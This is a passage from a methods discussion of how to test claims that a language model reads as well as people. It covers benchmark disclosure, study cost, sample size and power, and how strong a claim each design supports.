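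Independent testers disclose somewhat more than developers. Reuel and colleagues compared the two on 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results. Independent testers had disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, and developers had disclosed none. The researchers also found no link to a preregistered plan for any of the 635 benchmarks.

### The cost, and cheaper designs

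Wages for the design with 9,740 questions and 49 readers would be about $31,000, a serious expense for a university group but a minor one for a company that trains leading models. This estimate assumes one answer from a reader and three reference answers to each question. At two minutes per answer, that comes to about 1,300 hours, paid at $23.75 an hour, the highest rate in SuperGLUE. Writing the questions would cost extra. With whole novels or specialist documents, the total could be many times higher.

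The objection is a good reason to make a smaller claim, but it does not justify making the large claim on weak evidence. Leaving aside variation among readers, a developer with 1,000 independent questions has a 90% chance of showing equivalence within 4 points. With 200 questions, the margin for the same chance is 9 points. Either result could be worth publishing if the announcement states the margin.

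A small study can also refute parity. Cowley and colleagues compared people with an image-recognition system on 200 representative trials from a much larger set. When the object belonged to a class with only one earlier example, people were right on 95.8% of easy trials and the system on 54.4%. Detecting a gap that large doesn't take thousands of items, so a developer could begin with a few hundred questions and stop if people are far ahead. If the plan also allows stopping early for success, the early test needs a stricter threshold, because the developer gets two chances to pass.

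The first stage also shows how large the second must be. If exactly one side is right on 8% of questions instead of 15%, the number of questions needed for the 2-point margin falls from 4,060 to about 2,160. Having the model answer each question several times also helps and costs little. In an example by Miller, averaging four answers to each question halves the variance of a model's score. The developer should use the average, because picking the best answer would give the model an advantage over readers who answered once.

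Some ways of saving work weaken the comparison too much. Reusing an old human score avoids recruitment, but the individual answers are usually lost and the model may have trained on the questions. An expert panel can say what score would be worrying or useful, but not what score people would get. Using fewer passages but the same number of questions saves the question writers some work but loses most of the information.

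### One result in three wordings

Suppose the developer carries out the full design. The model answers 91.3% of the 9,740 questions correctly, and the readers average 90.8%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference, allowing for variation among passages and readers, runs from −0.5 to 1.5 points.

The most cautious wording makes a claim only about the test set: "The model answered 91.3% of these questions correctly, and 49 readers averaged 90.8%." Supporting this claim requires the two scores, the same questions and scoring for the model and the readers, and a description of the readers and their working conditions.

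A stronger wording is "On new questions of this kind, about texts from these four sources, the model is within 2 points of the average British adult who finished secondary school and reads English every day." This population claim needs random sampling of passages and readers, a margin set in advance, and an interval that lies inside that margin. It covers the four sources together, so the model could be 4 points ahead on newspapers and 4 behind on reviews and still pass. To make the claim for each source separately, the developer would need a full-size sample from each. If each of the four tests had 90% power and their results were independent, all four would succeed only about 66% of the time, even for a model that exactly matched people on every source.

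The strongest wording, "The model reads as well as people do," is a claim about ability, and it needs evidence that the study did not collect, however narrow its confidence interval. The developer would have to add longer and less familiar kinds of text, and questions that require inference or have no answer in the passage. It would also need to ask the model the same questions without the passages, to see how many it can answer from memory. Finally, it would have to alter passages so that the right answer changes, and check that the model gives the new answer as reliably as people who read the same altered text.
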